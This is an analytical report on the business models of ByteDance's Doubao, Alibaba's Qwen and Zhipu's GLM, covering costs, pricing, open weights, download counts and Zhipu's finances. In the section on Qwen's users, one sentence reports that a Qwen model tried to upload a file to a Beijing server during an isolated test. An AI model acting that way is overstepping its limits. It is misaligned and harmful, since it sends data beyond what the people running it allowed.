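Free users are the weakest point in this business because each extra Doubao user adds to ByteDance's costs, while an extra viewer on Douyin costs almost nothing. *豆包正式推出收费版，三档定价、最高一年6000元，贵不贵？* gives two estimates of Doubao's computing bill. LatePost put it at tens of millions of yuan a day, and the brokerage Guolian Minsheng Securities put it at 132 million to 240 million, even at the rates of the cheapest Doubao model. The higher estimate may include tokens used outside the free chatbot, which would explain part of the gap.

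According to LatePost, the app earned less than 1 million yuan a day in the first half of 2026, mostly from shopping commissions. That is at most half a Chinese cent per daily user on either estimate. Huxiu attributes a fall of more than 70% in ByteDance's 2025 net profit partly to AI costs, but this is difficult to check because ByteDance is private and does not publish its results.

On 24 June ByteDance introduced paid plans at 68, 200 and 500 yuan a month (about $10, $30 and $74) but kept ordinary chat free. Subscribers get larger allowances for office work, such as having Doubao operate a computer, fill in spreadsheets or build a simple website. One early subscriber told 路 that Doubao collected articles for her reports faster and more reliably on the cheapest plan than on the free version, but that she used up her allowance after making a few tables.

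Many people blamed the paid plans for a fall in Doubao's audience. 第一新声's *豆包开始收费，68元到5088元一档* (2026) reports that monthly users fell from 336 million in April to 330 million in May, after news of the charges got out. But the audience had already shrunk by 9 million between March and April, before the news, so the end of the holiday promotions may explain some of the decline. The audience reached a record in June, the month the charges began.

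ByteDance has not disclosed how many people pay. Morgan Stanley estimated annualised subscription revenue of $101 million to $1.5 billion, assuming that between 0.3% and 3% of users subscribe. That is less than 2 million yuan a day at the low end and about 28 million at the high end. The high figure might just about cover LatePost's estimate of the computing bill, but it would fall far short of the brokerage's estimate.

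ByteDance is more likely to make money from other products than from its chatbot. 澎湃新闻 reports that short dramas earned the company more than 1 billion yuan in one month, over 30 times what the chatbot was bringing in. ByteDance is also courting employers with Doubao Work, an office product tied closely to Feishu. It launched the product in August, after China's internet companies had spent billions of yuan on winning consumers, according to Yicai Global's *ByteDance Launches Doubao Work as China’s Tech Giants Pivot to Office AI* (2026). TechNode's *ByteDance opens Doubao Work’s AI coworkers to enterprise customers* (2026) reports that in December ByteDance let companies create shared AI "coworkers" in Doubao Work.

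ByteDance released a phone assistant for consumers in September. According to *Doubao consumer launch puts system-level AI agents in focus* (Ma, 2026), when a user asks for a car to the office, the assistant confirms the address, picks a type of vehicle and starts the order. Errands like this could bring in more commissions, but they take more computing than a chat.

### The models and why most are closed

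ByteDance released the Doubao 2.1 models in June, including a flagship, 2.1 Pro, and a lighter version called Turbo. *Token调用量增长超10倍！豆包大模型2.1上线* (张) explains that another version, Seed-Evolving, is updated two to four times a month, and customers get each update without changing their API connection. The models can interpret images and video as well as text, and ByteDance designed 2.1 Pro mainly for programming and long tasks. In one demonstration it coordinated more than 500 agents, which made over a thousand calls to software tools and built a 3D city with more than 100 buildings.

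Businesses pay 6 yuan per million input tokens and 30 yuan per million output tokens for 2.1 Pro. In a late 2025 interview with Gordon, the analyst Grace Shao said ByteDance's strength was images and video rather than text. ByteDance appears to be trying to improve at text with the 2.1 release.

Customers cannot download these models, most likely for commercial reasons. A company without an audience can publish a model's weights so that developers will spread it, but ByteDance can already promote its models through Douyin, and a business that downloaded Doubao 2.1 Pro would no longer need Volcano Engine to run it. As a result, outside developers cannot adapt the models, and foreign companies that don't want to send data to a Chinese cloud have little reason to consider them.

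The main exception is Seed-OSS, an open-weight series from ByteDance's research team, Seed. Yicai Global's *ByteDance Trains AI Models on Chinese Chips* (2026) reports that the team has completed the first and largest stage of its training on Chinese-made chips. ByteDance seldom discusses such details, and on 5 December 王 (2026), in *事关AI大模型，字节罕见发声！*, described a talk by Zhu Wenjia, who works on the later stages of training, as a rare exception. Zhu argued that a company that takes shortcuts now may never get close to the upper limit of machine intelligence.

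### Seedance and the copyright disputes

Seedance 2.0, which ByteDance launched in February 2026, makes short video clips with matching sound from text, pictures, audio or other videos. Its successor, Seedance 2.5, due in July, was to make clips of up to 30 seconds from as many as 50 reference items. That is very useful to a studio that wants a character to look the same in every scene, and equally useful to someone who wants to put a film company's character in a new scene.

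Hollywood objected almost at once. According to Caixin, users had made videos with recognisable copyrighted material, including Disney's. Li Liang, a vice president at Douyin, announced that ByteDance was temporarily suspending features that imitated real people's faces or generated recognisable characters. On 16 March the company halted Seedance 2.0's international release to strengthen its safeguards. These details come from a summary that Caixin labels as AI-generated. The summary misdates the launch in one place, but its timeline is otherwise consistent.

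According to Caixin, the dispute was about the videos people made. Blocking certain characters would not settle the separate legal question of whether ByteDance was entitled to train the model on copyrighted films. The halt does not seem to have slowed the model's rollout in China, where ByteDance opened Seedance 2.0 to business customers in a public test in early April, about two weeks later.

### Reach abroad and the TikTok settlement

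Doubao's audience is overwhelmingly Chinese. DoNews reported in March that most of the tokens ByteDance's models processed came from China, although use abroad was growing fast. ByteDance offers a foreign version of the chatbot, called Dola. Caixin reported that Dola's downloads nearly doubled in the last quarter of 2025, but its position is still far weaker than Doubao's. TikTok, with more than 1.5 billion monthly users, would be the obvious place to promote it.

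ByteDance faces political obstacles in the United States. Congress passed a law in 2024 to remove TikTok from American app stores unless ByteDance sold it, because officials feared that Beijing could obtain users' data or interfere with the videos they saw. Gordon reported in December 2025 that a joint venture would take over the American business, probably by 23 January 2026. ByteDance would keep less than 20%, and the rest would go to its existing American investors and new ones such as the software company Oracle.

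The settlement concerns the TikTok app and the algorithm that chooses its videos, so ByteDance would keep the Doubao models, and money from the deal could help pay for them. Vice President JD Vance put the sale price at $14 billion. Press reports suggested that ByteDance would still own the algorithm and might license it to the new company for as much as half of TikTok's American profits.

ByteDance stands to lose control over distribution. In China it can decide on its own to send Douyin's users to Doubao. As a minority owner of TikTok's American business, it would need its partners' agreement to do the same there. Officials who objected to Chinese control of a video feed would probably object at least as strongly to a Chinese chatbot that collects people's private questions.

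## Alibaba's freely downloadable models and the cloud business behind them

Unlike Doubao, Qwen has a following outside China, mainly because developers in any country can download many of its models for free. Alibaba released the first Qwen model in April 2023, and by August 2026 it had published the weights of more than 460, according to *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026). The smallest can run on a phone. The largest has 2.4 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights, and needs powerful servers. Alibaba's chatbot app is also called Qwen.

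### How a free model can bring in money

Alibaba hopes to earn money from free models in four steps:

1. Alibaba pays to train a model and publishes its weights.
2. Developers download the model and build products on it, paying Alibaba nothing.
3. Some products attract so many users that their developers need more computing power, and they rent it from Alibaba's cloud.
4. Some developers also want a stronger model for difficult tasks, and they buy access to one that Alibaba keeps closed.

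A small company that sells a program for answering hotel guests' emails could test a small Qwen model on an office computer for free, but it would need to rent servers once it had a thousand hotels as customers. It might also send the hardest emails, such as a complaint with a long contract attached, to Alibaba's strongest model, Qwen4-Max. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) lists that model's prices as $1.50 per million input tokens and $4.50 per million output tokens. Reading a 20,000-token contract and writing a 1,000-token reply would cost about 3.5 cents, roughly ten times as much as with Zhipu's GLM-5.3-Flash.

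There is good evidence that developers build on the models Alibaba gives away, but much less that this leads them to use Alibaba's servers. Alibaba released Qwen3 in 2025 under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute a model, so the hotel program could run just as well on Amazon's servers. Alibaba had restricted two versions of the previous generation, Qwen2.5, to research.

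*Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford policy brief (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), calls this approach "indirect monetization" and says it is not yet clear how lucrative it will be. The brief's examples of business customers, HP and AstraZeneca, come from Alibaba's own marketing. The brief also suggests that Singapore's decision to build its national language model on Qwen3 may bring Alibaba cloud business from across Southeast Asia.

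Money may not be the only reason for giving models away. Meinhardt and colleagues write that researchers at Chinese laboratories see open releases as a way to gain credibility abroad. The original maker can also benefit from outside developers' improvements, which give it some engineering work for free.

### What the cloud results show

Alibaba's cloud business is growing fast and accelerating. Its revenue was 36% higher in the last quarter of 2025 than a year earlier, according to Alibaba (2026). The table shows the two most recent quarters. The June figures come from Alibaba's *Announcement of the June Quarter 2026 Results* (2026), and the September figures from *阿里最新财报：云外部收入增长64%* (陈, 2026) and *连续13个季度三位数增长，阿里AI商业化进入收获期* (程, 2026).

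| | April to June 2026 | July to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud revenue | 48.4 billion yuan | 61.0 billion yuan |
| Growth from a year earlier | 45% | 53% |
| AI-related product revenue | 12.4 billion yuan | 17.9 billion yuan |
| AI-related share of cloud revenue | 26% | 29% |
| Cloud profit margin (adjusted) | 12% | 14.5% |
| Capital spending, whole company | 67.7 billion yuan | 50.5 billion yuan |

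AI-related revenue grew by 45% between these two quarters. It has at least doubled from a year earlier in each of the past 13 quarters. Alibaba attributed growth in recurring revenue from outside customers largely to their adoption of AI products, according to Telecompaper's *Alibaba revenue jumps 10% in September quarter on AI cloud growth*.

It is much harder to tell how much of this growth comes from Qwen's popularity. 陈 reports that demand came from AI laboratories that train and run models, and from internet companies, carmakers, robot makers, financial firms and biotech companies. A laboratory that trains its own model on Alibaba's servers would need them whether or not Qwen was free. The figure for AI-related revenue does not separate such customers from developers who started with a free Qwen model.

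ByteDance keeps its best models closed, yet the number of very large customers on its cloud, Volcano Engine, doubled in about six months. A cloud business can evidently grow very fast without free models, although free models may still help Alibaba, especially abroad, where ByteDance's cloud is less prominent.

Both companies can also claim to lead the Chinese market. Alibaba cites the research firm Omdia, which gave it 38.1% of China's AI cloud market in 2025, while Volcano Engine handled the most tokens on public clouds. Both claims can be true if, as seems likely, Omdia counts rented servers, because a customer who runs a downloaded Qwen model on a rented server pays for the server but buys no tokens.

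Alibaba's model laboratories belong to a heavily loss-making division called AI Labs and Applications, which also includes the Qwen app and QwenWork, an AI agent for offices. In the June quarter, the division had an adjusted operating loss of 13.9 billion yuan (about $2 billion) on revenue of 3.3 billion, while the cloud division earned an adjusted operating profit of 5.6 billion. Together they lost about 8.2 billion yuan. The AI division's loss probably includes the cost of running and promoting the app, so it overstates what Alibaba spends on free models. SmartArena's *Alibaba zvýšila štvrťročné tržby o 10 %, cloud o 53 %* (2026) reports that the loss from AI applications also deepened in the September quarter, probably compared with a year earlier.

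Alibaba can also earn money from Qwen through online shopping. The Qwen app connects to Taobao, Alibaba's main shopping site, and the company said in August that 250 million people had tried AI-assisted shopping in the app. That figure is a running total since the app's launch, so it cannot be compared with the monthly counts for Doubao, and it does not show how many of these people bought anything or came back.

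### How Hugging Face counts downloads

TIME based its case for Alibaba on more than one billion downloads and 200,000 derivative models, and most public evidence on both comes from Hugging Face. The site keeps each model in its own folder and counts a download when a computer requests a particular file in it, usually a small configuration file that software needs before it can load the model. Counting only that file keeps a model in 30 pieces from registering as 30 downloads. But the total doesn't show how many people downloaded a model, because one person can trigger the count many times, and software can trigger it just by checking whether its saved copy is up to date.

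Suppose a software company automatically tests every change its engineers make. Each test starts on a blank machine, which downloads a small Qwen model, runs a few checks and erases everything. At 200 tests a day, the company generates 6,000 downloads in a 30-day month, even if it has no customers.

A bank could download one Qwen model, copy it to its own servers and let 40,000 employees use it every day for a year. If its software always loaded the local copy, Hugging Face would count one download. A ranking by downloads would therefore put the software company far ahead of the bank.

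Meinhardt and colleagues explain that the adoption of open-weight models is hard to measure because people can run them on any sufficiently powerful computer. No central source covers all of that use, so researchers have to rely on partial indicators, such as downloads, derivative models and the traffic of services that run models for others. By contrast, ByteDance can count every request to a closed model such as Doubao 2.1 Pro.

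Reports also differ on what Qwen's download totals cover. Rai, a Bloomberg reporter, wrote in August that Qwen had more than three billion downloads "in the past six months". China Daily's *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026) describes the three billion as a cumulative total across all platforms, including ModelScope, Alibaba's own site for sharing models. It gives 2.045 billion for Hugging Face alone in 2026, citing a report that Hugging Face published in August. China Daily's account is more convincing because it explains how the two numbers fit together, although the newspaper is state-owned and has no reason to play down Qwen's success.

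*Economies of Open Intelligence*, a study of Hugging Face's weekly records, covers 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models over the five years to August 2025. Qwen alone would have nearly matched that with two billion downloads in about seven months. Some of the increase must be real, but a jump this large suggests that the two counts used different rules, that automated downloads have multiplied, or both.

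### How Hugging Face counts derivatives

Hugging Face identifies a derivative mainly from its page, where the uploader can name the original model. The count also includes compressed copies made to fit on smaller computers. It leaves out versions of Qwen that companies adapt but never upload.

The published totals vary widely. Hugging Face found 113,000 models that used Qwen as their base in mid-2025, and more than 200,000 that carried a Qwen tag, a much looser link. Constellation Research quotes a count of 151,448 derivatives from Hugging Face's summer 2026 report. 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026) reports that the number had passed 170,000 by the autumn report.

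| Date | Qwen derivatives | What the count covers | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | Over 113,000 | Models on Hugging Face with Qwen as their base | Hugging Face |
| Mid-2025 | Over 200,000 | Models on Hugging Face with a Qwen tag | Hugging Face |
| April 2026 | Over 200,000 | Not stated | AASTOCKS, from TIME |
| August 2026 | 151,448 | Derivatives on Hugging Face | Constellation Research |
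| August 2026 | Over 300,000 | Not stated; Alibaba's own figure | Rai |
| Late November 2026 | Over 170,000 | Probably derivatives on Hugging Face | 凤凰网 |

TIME's April figure is higher than the August count of derivatives on Hugging Face, so TIME probably used a count of tagged models or one that included other sites. Alibaba's figure of 300,000 probably also came from such a count.

Hugging Face's own figures are not fully consistent either. In its summer report, it says developers added roughly 180 to 210 Qwen derivatives a day in the first seven months of 2026. Counting back from 151,448 at that rate gives 107,000 to 113,000 derivatives at the start of the year, no more than the site had already reported for mid-2025. Developers seem unlikely to have stopped adapting Qwen for half a year, so Hugging Face probably changed its counting method or removed some models.

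Most derivatives probably have few users. 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* cites the summer report's finding that 85.6% of all models on Hugging Face had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, while 1.5% accounted for 99.2% of downloads. These shares cover the whole site, but there is little reason to think Qwen's derivatives differ much.

### Is Qwen the world's most popular open model family?

TIME's description is right if popularity means downloads and derivatives on Hugging Face. In 2026, Qwen had about five times as many downloads there as Google's models, which had 418 million, and about nine times as many as Meta's, which had 227 million. Rai compares the Google and Meta figures with Qwen's total of three billion, which includes downloads from other sites and so overstates its lead on Hugging Face. Qwen also had more derivatives than Google and Meta combined.

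Meinhardt and colleagues report that Qwen overtook Meta's Llama as the most downloaded family of language models on Hugging Face in September 2025. *The ATOM Report* (2026), which tracks open models, found that Chinese models as a group had overtaken American ones in cumulative downloads by August 2025 and were more than 400 million ahead by March 2026.

Qwen owes its lead in downloads mostly to small models. In Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models*, five small Qwen3 models, the largest with 8 billion parameters, had more downloads in a single December than all the tracked models from OpenAI, Mistral, Nvidia, Zhipu, Moonshot and MiniMax combined. Across Hugging Face, models with fewer than 1 billion parameters account for 83% of historical downloads among models of known size, and those with more than 100 billion for only 1%. Automated tests may be part of the reason,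 since small models take less time and bandwidth to download repeatedly.

Alibaba's small models are easy to try and adapt, but a company that can run one on a single machine has little need to rent servers. Alibaba's cloud business benefits more if using a small model leads the company to adopt a larger one later.

Other measures of popularity give different results. DeepSeek had the most followers of any organisation on Hugging Face in February, and Qwen was fourth. Chinese models held the top six places this summer on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to models from many companies, according to *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国* (龙). The article names Tencent, Xiaomi, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Zhipu among their makers, but not Alibaba. OpenRouter's customers pay for models that run on someone else's servers, so its ranking doesn't count people who run Qwen on their own machines. Even so,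 the most downloaded family of models may not be the most used.

The Qwen models that TIME calls "open-source" are, strictly speaking, "open-weight", and the same is true of other models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the training-data information that the standard definition of open source requires.

### Who uses Qwen, and for what

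Airbnb is the best-known Western user of Qwen. Its chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that the company relied heavily on Qwen for its customer-service assistant, alongside other companies' models, and called it fast and cheap. Pinterest's use is much less clear. Alibaba quotes TIME as saying that Qwen supports "operations" there, which could mean anything from a central part of the app to an internal tool. Either company may be using Qwen without paying Alibaba.

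Meta's use of Qwen is more surprising, because Qwen overtook Meta's own Llama models. Gordon reported in April that Meta had trained its Muse Spark model "partly off of Qwen". This most likely means that Meta trained the model on Qwen's outputs, a technique called distillation. That would have required only a few downloads, so a very important use of Qwen might barely affect the public download counts.

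DeepSeek, one of Alibaba's competitors, built several small versions of its R1 model by training existing Qwen models to imitate R1's step-by-step reasoning. This gave developers a cheaper way to get some of R1's ability. Singapore's national AI programme also chose Qwen3 as the base for its flagship language model. In both cases the new model starts from Qwen's weights, which is much stronger evidence of technical influence than a download.

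Rai reports that Alibaba also sells Qwen through its cloud to businesses in Southeast Asia and Africa. These sales matter more to Alibaba's finances than Airbnb's endorsement, because the customers already use its servers. But Alibaba does not report these sales separately in its cloud results.

Some foreign customers may hesitate for security reasons. Stan writes that Cohere, a Canadian AI company, said in October that an open Qwen model had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during an isolated test. Model weights cannot send files by themselves, but an AI agent can try to if its owner gives it network access. Customers who run Qwen on their own computers therefore keep their data away from Alibaba only if the software around the model is also secure.

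### A new team and a closed flagship

Qwen's lead developer, Lin Junyang, left in March 2026. That month Alibaba also moved its AI research laboratory, Qwen and an enterprise AI division into a new group called Alibaba Token Hub, supervised directly by chief executive Eddie Wu. In a letter quoted by Gordon, Wu said the group's mission was to "create tokens, deliver tokens and apply tokens". Alibaba can charge for tokens but not for downloads, so the new name suggests a greater interest in paid products. It is unclear whether the reorganisation was related to Lin's departure.

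China Daily reported in August that a former Qwen engineer, possibly Lin, had started an AI company in Shanghai. Losing experienced staff is a risk for a family of models that depends on frequent releases, but Alibaba has kept up the pace so far. In August it launched Qwen3.8-Max within three months of the previous version. Qwen3.8-27B, a smaller model released the same month, received more than 13,000 likes on Hugging Face in its first month, a record for the site, according to 凤凰网.

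Alibaba's policy on openness has changed more than once. Gordon reported in April that Alibaba, like Zhipu, had kept some of its latest models closed, at least at first. In August, Alibaba published the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, which has 2.4 trillion parameters. On 16 November it launched Qwen4-Max, which is the same size, but kept the weights closed. Given the closed models Gordon reported in the spring, this looks more like a return to selective openness than the break with earlier flagships that Stan describes.

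Keeping the flagship closed makes commercial sense. If Alibaba published the weights, another cloud company could run Qwen4-Max and undercut Alibaba's price without having paid to train the model. Alibaba also gives up few downloads, since very large models account for only about 1% of past downloads. And it needs the income, because it spent 34.5 billion yuan more cash than it generated in the September quarter. Its finance chief, Xu Hong, said he wanted to end this outflow as soon as possible.

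By not making Qwen4-Max downloadable, Alibaba loses influence among companies that want to adapt a very large model. Gordon reports that Cursor, an American maker of programming software, built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5. A company with similar plans would have to use Alibaba's older Qwen3.8-Max or go to a competitor. Alibaba is trying to win such customers with lower running costs instead. On Alibaba's own test of office work, the average cost of a task fell from $4.43 with Qwen3.8-Max to $1.67 with Qwen4-Max.

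Alibaba's smaller models remain free to download. 钛媒体's *阿里正式发布Qwen4* reported at the launch that Alibaba would open the small and medium-sized Qwen4 models one after another. On 4 December TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026) covered the release of one with 35 billion parameters. It uses only about 3 billion of them at a time (the "A3B" in its name), which makes it much cheaper to run than its size suggests. Alibaba designed it for programming and other long tasks on customers' own machines.

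## Zhipu, a small listed company that sells access to its models

Zhipu has to rely on revenue from its GLM models because it has neither ByteDance's audience nor Alibaba's cloud business. TIME chose the company for GLM-5's test results. The magazine's comparison with American models closely matches one in Zhipu's technical report, *GLM-5* (2026). Zhipu had been listed in Hong Kong for about a month when it released GLM-5 in February. It had earned most of its 2025 revenue from a different business, which it has since let shrink.

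### From custom installations to coding subscriptions

Zhipu grew out of Tsinghua University in Beijing in 2019. Its founder, Tang Jie, is a professor of computer science there, and more than 70% of its researchers are current or former students of his department, according to an article by the Chinese outlet 36Kr, translated by the business site KrASIA. Much of the article relies on unnamed employees and shareholders, so its financial details are less certain than the published accounts.

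For years Zhipu mostly installed models on the computers of government bodies and large companies. Each contract was different, and more contracts meant hiring more people. One employee told 36Kr that staff attended meetings on customers' behalf, prepared their slides and even picked up their children to get a project signed off sooner. A model that led the field when a project began could also be behind its competitors by the time Zhipu finished installing it.

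DeepSeek's R1 model hurt this business badly in early 2025. It performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 at roughly a thirtieth of the price, and anyone could download it. A Zhipu employee who handled installations took five or six calls a day over the Lunar New Year holiday, mostly from customers who wanted DeepSeek instead. Another employee estimated that nearly 30% of customers switched, and said Zhipu offered steep discounts to keep some of the others.

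In May 2025 Zhipu's leaders held an emergency meeting and decided to stop building separate models for text, images and programming, and instead train one large model on reasoning, coding and agent tasks. Quite a few shareholders objected to the cost. The plan was also a poor fit for existing customers, since a client who wanted only a customer-service bot would have to run a much bigger model.

The result, GLM-4.5, came out in July 2025, three months late, and programmers liked it. Some called it a cheaper alternative to Claude, because it came close to Claude Sonnet 4 on some coding tests at about a seventh of the price. Its popularity with programmers was partly luck. An employee told 36Kr that Zhipu had not prioritized coding over its other two aims when training began, and customers then kept asking for help with software work. In September Zhipu launched the GLM Coding Plan, a subscription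 that lets programmers use the model inside their coding tools.

Zhipu has since largely given up on consumers. Its ChatGLM app had 10.43 million monthly users in March 2025, when Doubao had 97.36 million by the same count. About ten researchers now train its image and video models, compared with around 100 who work on text and code.

### Why Zhipu publishes its weights

Zhipu released GLM-5 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy, change and sell the model. Zhipu therefore has to compete with cloud companies that sell the same model, and it probably accepts this for commercial reasons.

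Few customers can run the model themselves. Hugging Face's *GLM-5* estimates that running it takes at least eight of Nvidia's H200 chips, even with the weights stored in a compact form, and calls it an API model for 99% of users. If those eight chips cost $20 an hour to rent, or $480 a day, a firm that would spend $50 a day on Zhipu's API gains nothing by downloading the weights unless it needs to keep its data in-house.

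Open weights also advertise Zhipu's models at little cost. A salesperson told 36Kr that Zhipu has little money for marketing and instead gives potential large customers and well-known developers free early access. Before GLM-5 launched, it appeared anonymously on OpenRouter as "Pony Alpha" and processed more than 40 billion tokens on its first day. Downloadable models also reassure companies that they could move to another supplier if Zhipu raised its prices or left the market, which probably matters most to foreign customers.

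Other cloud providers also help sell Zhipu's models. An Alibaba Cloud salesperson told 36Kr that by July the company was recommending GLM-5.2 directly to customers, although Alibaba makes the competing Qwen models. ByteDance's Volcano Engine promoted it too. According to KrASIA, cloud providers earn a share of the revenue when they sell other companies' models, so they have a reason to promote whichever models customers want.

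Zhipu does not always release a model's weights when it announces the model. It announced GLM-5.4 on 23 November without them, and Willison (2026), in *GLM-5.4*, quotes the company's promise to release them "after completing necessary safety hardening". Safety may well be the reason, but the delay also makes Zhipu the only seller of its newest model for a while. That is valuable when a competitor may overtake the model within weeks. Moonshot's Kimi K3, for example, replaced GLM-5.2 as the top-ranked open model after about a month.

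### The sale through Amazon's Bedrock

On 6 October, Amazon added GLM-5.3 to Bedrock, its service for selling access to AI models, and agreed to pay Zhipu a share of the revenue based on use, according to 每日经济新闻's *智谱GLM-5.3上架Amazon Bedrock* (2026).

Before GLM-5.3, Amazon's cloud division had added Zhipu's GLM 4.7 to Bedrock on 10 February, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock adds support for six fully-managed open weights models* (2026), and GLM 5 on 18 March, according to AWS's *Minimax M2.5 and GLM 5 models now available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026). The revenue share seems to be new. The MIT licence let Amazon sell GLM-5 without paying Zhipu, so it is unclear why Amazon agreed to pay for a later model. It may have wanted technical help or early access to new releases, or the newer model may have come with different terms.

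钛媒体's *GLM-5.3上架Amazon，智谱打开海外收入分成通道* reports that Zhipu has made similar deals with several other foreign clouds and with Alibaba Cloud, and that Huawei's cloud intends to follow.

The reports give no percentage for Zhipu's share, but even a modest one could be worth having. Zhipu pays for the computing behind its own API, so at its first-half margin it keeps about $25 of every $100 customers spend there. Amazon pays for the computing on Bedrock, so a 25% share of customers' spending would leave Zhipu about as well off, and Zhipu wouldn't have to find any chips. Foreign companies may also find it easier to send data to Amazon than to a Chinese company.

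### The accounts for the first half of 2026

Zhipu published its first half-year results as a listed company on 31 August. *云端商业化提速，智谱上半年营收同比增近400%* (李, 2026) gives the 2026 figures below, and some of the 2025 figures are calculated from the growth rates it reports.

| Million yuan | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 191 | 954 |
| of which API platform | 29 | 825 |
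| of which models installed for customers | 148 | 67 |
| of which AI agents for companies | 14 | 56 |
| Gross margin | 50.0% | 26.4% |
| Gross margin of the API platform | -0.4% | 24.6% |
| Research spending | 1,595 | 2,131 |
| Net loss | 2,357 | 2,072 |

Revenue rose 399.7%, and the API platform, which includes the coding subscriptions, brought in 86.5% of it. A year earlier its share was 15.2%.

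Zhipu's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers (mostly computing), almost halved in the year to the first half of 2026. The API platform went from a tiny loss to a decent margin, but it was still less profitable than the rest of the business, which installs models for customers, and it grew much faster. In the first half of 2025, the API platform was a small part of the company, and the installation business had a margin of about 59%. A year later the API platform dominated, and the installation business had shrunk and its margin had fallen to about 38%.

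Zhipu attributes the better API margin to higher volume, higher prices and cheaper inference. It raised the price of its coding subscription by 30% in February, when GLM-5 came out. It also says that its average API price has roughly doubled since the start of the year, while its computing cost per token has fallen by about 80%. If the API platform roughly broke even at the start of the year, these changes would produce a margin of about 90%, far above the reported 24.6%. Part of the gap arises because the reported margin averages six months in which prices and costs were still changing. The cost figure may also leave out some expenses, such as chips that Zhipu rents but does not fully use.

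Prices vary widely within the GLM family. GLM-5 cost $1.00 per million input tokens and $3.20 per million output tokens at launch. Summarising the 20,000-token document from the earlier example would cost about 2.3 cents with GLM-5 and a third of a cent with GLM-5.3-Flash, a later and much smaller model.

Large customers account for much of the growth. The ten biggest users' average daily calls rose 98-fold from the start of the year to late August, while total token use rose more than 40-fold. Calls and tokens are different units, but the gap suggests that Zhipu now depends more on a few customers, any of whom could switch to another model fairly easily.

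Zhipu spent 2.2 times its revenue on research. After paying for computing, it had about 252 million yuan left, less than an eighth of what it spent on research. At the same margin, it would need about 8 billion yuan in revenue every six months to cover research alone. Its net loss narrowed by 12.1%, but its adjusted loss, which excludes share-based pay and other non-cash items, widened to 1.96 billion yuan.

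### $142 million in six months and $1.6 billion a year

The Information's *Chinese AI Model Firm Z.ai’s API Sales Surge in First Half* converts the half-year revenue to $142 million. On the day the results came out, Zhipu's managers told investors that annualised revenue had reached $1.6 billion in August, according to 财新网's *智谱上半年营收9.54亿元增400% 8月ARR为16亿美元* (2026). Doubling the half-year revenue gives $284 million, less than a fifth of the August figure.

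Both figures can be right. Annualised revenue of $1.6 billion means revenue of about $133 million in August, a twelfth of that amount. Zhipu would then have earned nearly as much in August as in the whole first half, which is plausible given how fast its sales were growing. The monthly figures in this table are invented, but they add up to the real half-year total.

| Month | Revenue in the month | Multiplied by twelve |
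|---|---|---|
| January | $5 million | $60 million |
| February | $8 million | $96 million |
| March | $13 million | $156 million |
| April | $21 million | $252 million |
| May | $35 million | $420 million |
| June | $60 million | $720 million |
| Total | $142 million | |

Revenue would have to grow by about 50% a month to rise from $60 million in June to $133 million in August. That is slightly slower than the growth in the table, and it fits reasonably well with the $1 billion in annualised revenue that 财新网 gives for early July. KrASIA reports a shareholder's estimate of $500 million to $600 million in annualised revenue for May. That is a bit higher than this growth rate implies, perhaps because the estimate referred to the last days of the month or included contracts that Zhipu had not yet billed.

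The August figure is a much weaker guide to what Zhipu will earn in a year. GLM-5.3 came out that month, and customers were so eager that one shouted at a salesperson because its API was late. Multiplying the figure by twelve assumes that customers will keep spending at that rate, but the leading open model can change in weeks. Even if they did, and Zhipu kept its first-half margin, it would have about 2.9 billion yuan a year left after computing costs, less than the roughly 4.3 billion a year it was spending on research.

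### The share price

Zhipu sold its shares at HK$116.2 each when it listed on 8 January. According to Hugging Face, the sale raised $558 million and valued the company at $7.1 billion. *Zhipu AI market cap tops HK$1 trillion after GLM-5.2 release* (Feng, 2026) reports the June peak. The later prices come from 每日经济新闻's *港股智谱跌超10%* (2026), 李, 东方财富网's *智谱一度跌超10%* (2026) and 每日经济新闻's *智谱港股跌超10%* (2026). The April price is an estimate from AASTOCKS's figures.

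| Date in 2026 | Price per share | Occasion |
|---|---|---|
| 8 January | HK$116.2 | Issue price |
| 30 April | About HK$868 | Three days after the date on TIME's AI list |
| 22 June | HK$2,980 | Peak during the day, after the release of GLM-5.2 |
| 26 June | HK$2,092 | Fall of more than 10% |
| July | HK$1,588 | Sale of new shares to investors |
| 30 October | HK$491.4 | Fall of more than 7% |
| 20 November | HK$323.6 | Fall of more than 10% |

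On the morning of 22 June, Zhipu's share price rose by as much as 42%, but within four days it had returned to its earlier level. By 20 November it was 89% below the peak, though still nearly three times the issue price. It fell by more than 11% on 25 November and by more than 10% on 2 December, according to 东方财富网's *港股大模型股震荡走低 智谱跌超11%* (2026) and *港股大模型股冲高回落 智谱跌超10%* (2026).

The price-to-sales ratio is a company's market value divided by its yearly revenue. Investors often use it for companies that make no profit. Zhipu had 487.6 million shares at the end of November, according to its monthly return to the Hong Kong exchange, *股份发行人证券变动的月报表2026年11月* (2026). About 20 million of these came from the July sale, so there were probably about 468 million in June. At HK$2,980 each, they were worth HK$1.39 trillion, or about $178 billion. 财新网 reports that installations brought in 534 million yuan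 in 2025, or 73.7% of revenue, which puts total revenue for the year at about 725 million yuan ($108 million). **At its peak, Zhipu was therefore worth about 1,650 times its 2025 sales.**

That ratio slightly overstates how expensive the shares were, since investors were paying for growth that had already begun. Against early July's annualised revenue of $1 billion, the ratio was about 180, which was still extremely high. 36Kr calculated that even at a market value of HK$1 trillion, Zhipu's ratio was more than five times Anthropic's. By 20 November, Zhipu was worth about $20 billion, or roughly 13 times its annualised revenue in August.

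Zhipu benefited from the boom by raising about HK$31.4 billion ($4 billion) in July, when it sold roughly 4% of its shares. That was more than seven times what it had raised at its listing. By 20 November, the buyers had a paper loss of about 80%.

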